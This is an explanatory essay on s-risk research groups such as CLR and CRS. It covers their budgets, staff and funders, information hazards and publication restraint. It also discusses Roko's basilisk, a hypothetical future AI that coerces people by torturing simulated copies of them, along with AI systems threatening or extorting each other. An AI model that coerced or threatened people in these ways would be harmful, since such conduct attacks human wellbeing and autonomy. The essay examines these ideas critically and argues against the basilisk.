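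The fall in the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) spending after 2024 was less severe than it looks. The 2025 budget leaves out depreciation and the fund from which CLR makes grants to other researchers, and CLR also moved out of an expensive office. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) show that rent, maintenance, a provision for repairs to the old office and the write-off of its fittings cost about £1 million that year, compared with £857,000 for staff. CLR budgeted only £138,000 for rent in 2025.

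CLR had an average of 17 staff in 2024, up from 13 the year before, but departures in 2024 and 2025 forced it to cut back its community-building work. Late in 2025 it appealed for $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026. It hoped to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. By summer 2026 it had added one person to the empirical team, while another had gone on a sabbatical that might become permanent.

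### The Center for Reducing Suffering

CRS is much smaller and studies a wider range of subjects, including politics and ethics as well as AI. In late 2025 it grew from three people to seven, equivalent to about five working full-time. Its budget had been around $125,000 a year, and it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). When a reader asked how seven people could live on so little, one of the founders replied that pay was moderate, that several people were part-time and that he didn't need a regular salary.

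CRS mainly produces books and essays, which it gives away. Magnus Vinding, the other founder, has written *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), *Reasoned Politics* (2022) and *Compassionate Purpose* (2026). CRS also runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks. Its *Strategic plan* compares its approach to investing money to spend later, because much of its work is meant to make people better at reducing suffering in the future. Such work is cheap, but its success is hard to judge from year to year.

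### Groups and funders with overlapping aims

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, has far more money than either organisation. It funds work on conflict between AI systems, malevolent and fanatical leaders, and AI welfare, all of which bear on s-risks. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry says it gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, roughly 15 times CLR's budget that year. In 2021, under an earlier name, it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to help set up a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. Conitzer helped introduce safe Pareto improvements.

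Counting only the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering understates the amount of work that could reduce s-risks. Rethink Priorities, for example, plans research on digital minds, within a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 that covers many other subjects. Most people doing such work probably don't think of themselves as s-risk researchers, and they would have less reason to continue if their usual concerns favored a different topic.

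### A field that depends on few people and funders

CLR and CRS together had about 22 full-time-equivalent staff, based on CLR's average for 2024 and CRS's team in late 2025. Baumann has been a trustee of CLR since 2021, and Daniel is also a trustee. Such overlaps are normal in a new field and make cooperation easier, but they also mean that the people who check an argument have often known its author for years and learned the subject from the same essays.

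Funding is just as concentrated. Grants made up 91% of CLR's income in 2024. CLR names Community Foundation Ireland, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as institutional funders. The share of its income from "related parties", meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity, fell from 54% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. CRS relies entirely on individual donors, so no single foundation can close it by withdrawing its money, but it has much smaller reserves than CLR.

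A funding shortfall made CLR cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff volunteered for pay cuts. CLR ended that year with a surplus of about £1 million, but a researcher who needed a secure income might have left before the funding recovered. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which used to receive donations on CLR's behalf, has since closed. Macroscopic Ventures also invested in two early funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic, so some of the money for studying the dangers of AI may depend on Anthropic's success.

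### Information hazards

In 2011 Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are an obvious example. Even public facts can be hazardous to discuss, because discussion draws attention to them. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

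S-risk research could create hazards of both kinds. Researchers who study threats between AI systems have to describe which threats would be effective, and discussing the worst things a dictator could do might give dictators ideas. An idea may also distress readers even if nobody ever acts on it. The best-known case involves both a threat and distress.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user named Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko imagined a future AI that would do so much good that many people would die for each day its creation was delayed. The AI might therefore want to encourage people in the past to work harder on creating it. It could do so by punishing anyone who had known that it might exist but hadn't helped, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. It would have no reason to punish people who had never thought of it,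 because the threat couldn't have influenced them. Reading the argument therefore seemed to put the reader in danger, and people named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

The argument assumes that two agents can influence each other without contact if each can predict what the other will do. Suppose two people in separate rooms will each get $10 if they both choose the same colour. If each knows that the other thinks exactly as she does, they can succeed without communicating. Some researchers, including some at CLR, take seriously the possibility that advanced AI systems could trade in a similar way. They call this acausal trade.

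Most people who have examined the basilisk reject it, for several reasons. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make it exist any earlier, so the punishment would waste resources. Punishment would benefit the AI only if people in 2010 could predict whether it would carry out the threat and acted on that prediction, but they knew almost nothing about how such an AI would work. The AI could therefore benefit from any fear people felt without punishing anyone, because their fear didn't depend on what it would actually do.

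Refusing to give in would also remove the reason for the threat, as in Bob's dealings with Alice. And the basilisk is only one of many imaginable AIs. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a million chance of an AI that tortures people who didn't help build it, and the same chance of one that tortures people who did. Helping then leaves her risk unchanged. Many people also doubt that they have a selfish reason to fear what happens to a copy of themselves, though the copy's suffering would matter morally if it could feel.

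These objections show that the basilisk is a weak example of a threat against simulated minds, but they don't rule out every such threat. Two AI systems that can inspect each other's programs could predict each other far better than a person in 2010 could predict a machine that didn't exist.

### What the deletion did

Yudkowsky deleted the post, angrily rebuked Roko and banned discussion of the idea on the site for about five years. He later explained he hadn't thought the argument was correct. He objected to someone publishing an idea they believed could harm readers, and he worried that a better version might exist.

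The ban made the idea famous. Copies spread to other sites, and in 2014 the online magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many outsiders assumed that Yudkowsky and his readers believed in the basilisk, since it was hard to see why else he would ban discussion of it. The ban also prevented people on LessWrong from explaining what was wrong with the argument, so frightened readers had to look for reassurance elsewhere.

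This is a good reason not to delete something after thousands of people may have seen it, but it is weaker evidence about keeping an idea private from the start. Nearly all famous cases of suppression are failures, because if someone thought of a dangerous idea in 2010 and told nobody, nobody else would know about it.

### Restraint and scrutiny

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to publish a detailed account of how AI systems might threaten each other. Publishing has a 10% chance of leading a reader to a defence that prevents 20 units of suffering, so the expected benefit is 2 units. The account might also help someone cause 1,000 units of suffering. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 1 unit and she should publish, but if it is one in 200, the expected harm is 5 units and she shouldn't. She probably can't tell which estimate is closer to the true chance.

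Her colleagues' decisions matter too. Suppose the account is too dangerous to publish and ten people have independently worked it out. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will publish it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. One remedy is for those who know about an idea to discuss it before any of them publishes, which is much easier in a field of 50 people than in one of 5,000.

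The harm from secrecy is easy to overlook because nobody sees the mistakes that outsiders would have found. In February 2026, CLR invited people from other organisations to a workshop on its proposals for AI companies. They told CLR that it needed to do more basic conceptual work and should test models for behaviour that is clearly bad. CLR changed its agenda in response, so research that fewer people have seen probably also contains problems that outsiders would notice.

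CLR described much of its 2025 research on when to intervene against s-risks as "non-public". It gave no reason in its annual review, and the work may have been unfinished or of little interest to outsiders rather than dangerous. CLR did publish a memo summarising some earlier internal research. It also sends some internal documents to outside researchers and submits papers to journals, so outsiders can assess the parts it shares. But the unpublished work guides its choice of projects, so donors who want to know whether those projects might backfire have to rely partly on CLR's own judgement.

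A reasonable rule for sharing information would depend on how specific it is. The general point that compassionate agents are vulnerable to threats is easy to think of and necessary for designing defences, so hiding it would achieve little. A researcher with a detailed plan for extorting a particular AI system could instead show it to the system's developers before anyone else. Most published work on s-risks is of the general kind. Researchers who withhold something could at least say so, and say roughly what it concerns and who has checked it.

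### Psychological costs

Althaus and Gloor warn that people who try to prevent terrible futures have to regularly think about vast amounts of suffering, which is often demotivating and "may result in depression". They cite no study for this. Nobody appears to have measured depression or anxiety among s-risk researchers, or tested how readers react to the subject. A survey of so few researchers could hardly be anonymous, and it would miss anyone who found the work unbearable and left.

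The closest research is on other frightening prospects, such as climate change. In 2021, Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. It found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. But climate change is already happening, and the respondents expect to live through more of it. S-risks are more remote, which may make them less upsetting for most people, though perhaps not for those who imagine them every day at work.

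Personal accounts are vivid but hard to interpret. Roko's post mentioned someone who had worried about the basilisk so much that they had terrible nightmares, and other readers later reported distress, but nobody knows how many people read the argument and were not bothered by it. People who already have obsessive or anxious thoughts may be at greater risk, because they find it especially hard to put aside an idea that seems dangerous to think about.

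The organisations offer some practical help. Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose* is partly about the personal difficulties of working to reduce suffering, and it includes research-based suggestions for coping and staying effective. CRS plans regular in-person meetings, and CLR offers calls with people considering a career in the field. Hilton advised newcomers to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantial in it. This might also keep them from feeling that they must act immediately on the first frightening argument they read.
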